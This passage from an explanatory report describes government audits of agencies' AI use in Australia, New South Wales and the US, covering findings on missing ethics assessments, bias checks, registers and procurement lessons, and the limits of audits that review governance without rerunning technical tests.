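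The Taxation Office audit found the agency's arrangements "partly effective". As of May 2024 the office had 43 of its own AI models in use, and by August 74% of them lacked a completed data ethics assessment. For the 14 newest models, the office had no clearly defined criteria the models had to meet before deployment and no evidence that it had assessed bias during development. Some staff had reviewed their own code changes. The office agreed to all seven recommendations and planned to have a common approach to monitoring its models by December 2026.

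These findings show that the technical standard's requirements on metrics, bias and monitoring address real gaps, but they predate the standard and so cannot show whether it works. Poole said that the office was in many ways ahead of most agencies, because its arrangements were mature enough to audit. If so, auditors at another agency in 2024 might have had less to examine.

More recent audits found gaps in transparency and record-keeping. The ANAO's review for 2025–26 found that the large bodies it examined had published statements on their use of AI where the rules required them, but these varied too much in detail to give the public a clear and consistent description. In New South Wales, state auditors reported in August 2026 on AI at ten agencies. According to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*, all ten kept a register, but only four recorded the AI they had formally assessed.

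The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its July 2025 report, *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies*, counted 1,110 uses of AI at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier. Agencies told GAO they found it hard to comply with federal policies while keeping up with the technology.

A second report, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), examined 13 purchases at four agencies and found that agencies should do more to collect and apply lessons from buying AI. According to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*, this gap limits agencies' ability to improve their testing. Neither report measures compliance with NIST's voluntary framework.

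Most of these audits examined policies, registers and approvals without rerunning the tests. The ANAO said in 2025 that it would continue to focus on governance while it built the skills for more technical audits. A governance audit could reveal a missing signature on the hardship system's release, but probably not that 600 urgent claims were too few to demonstrate a 5% miss rate.
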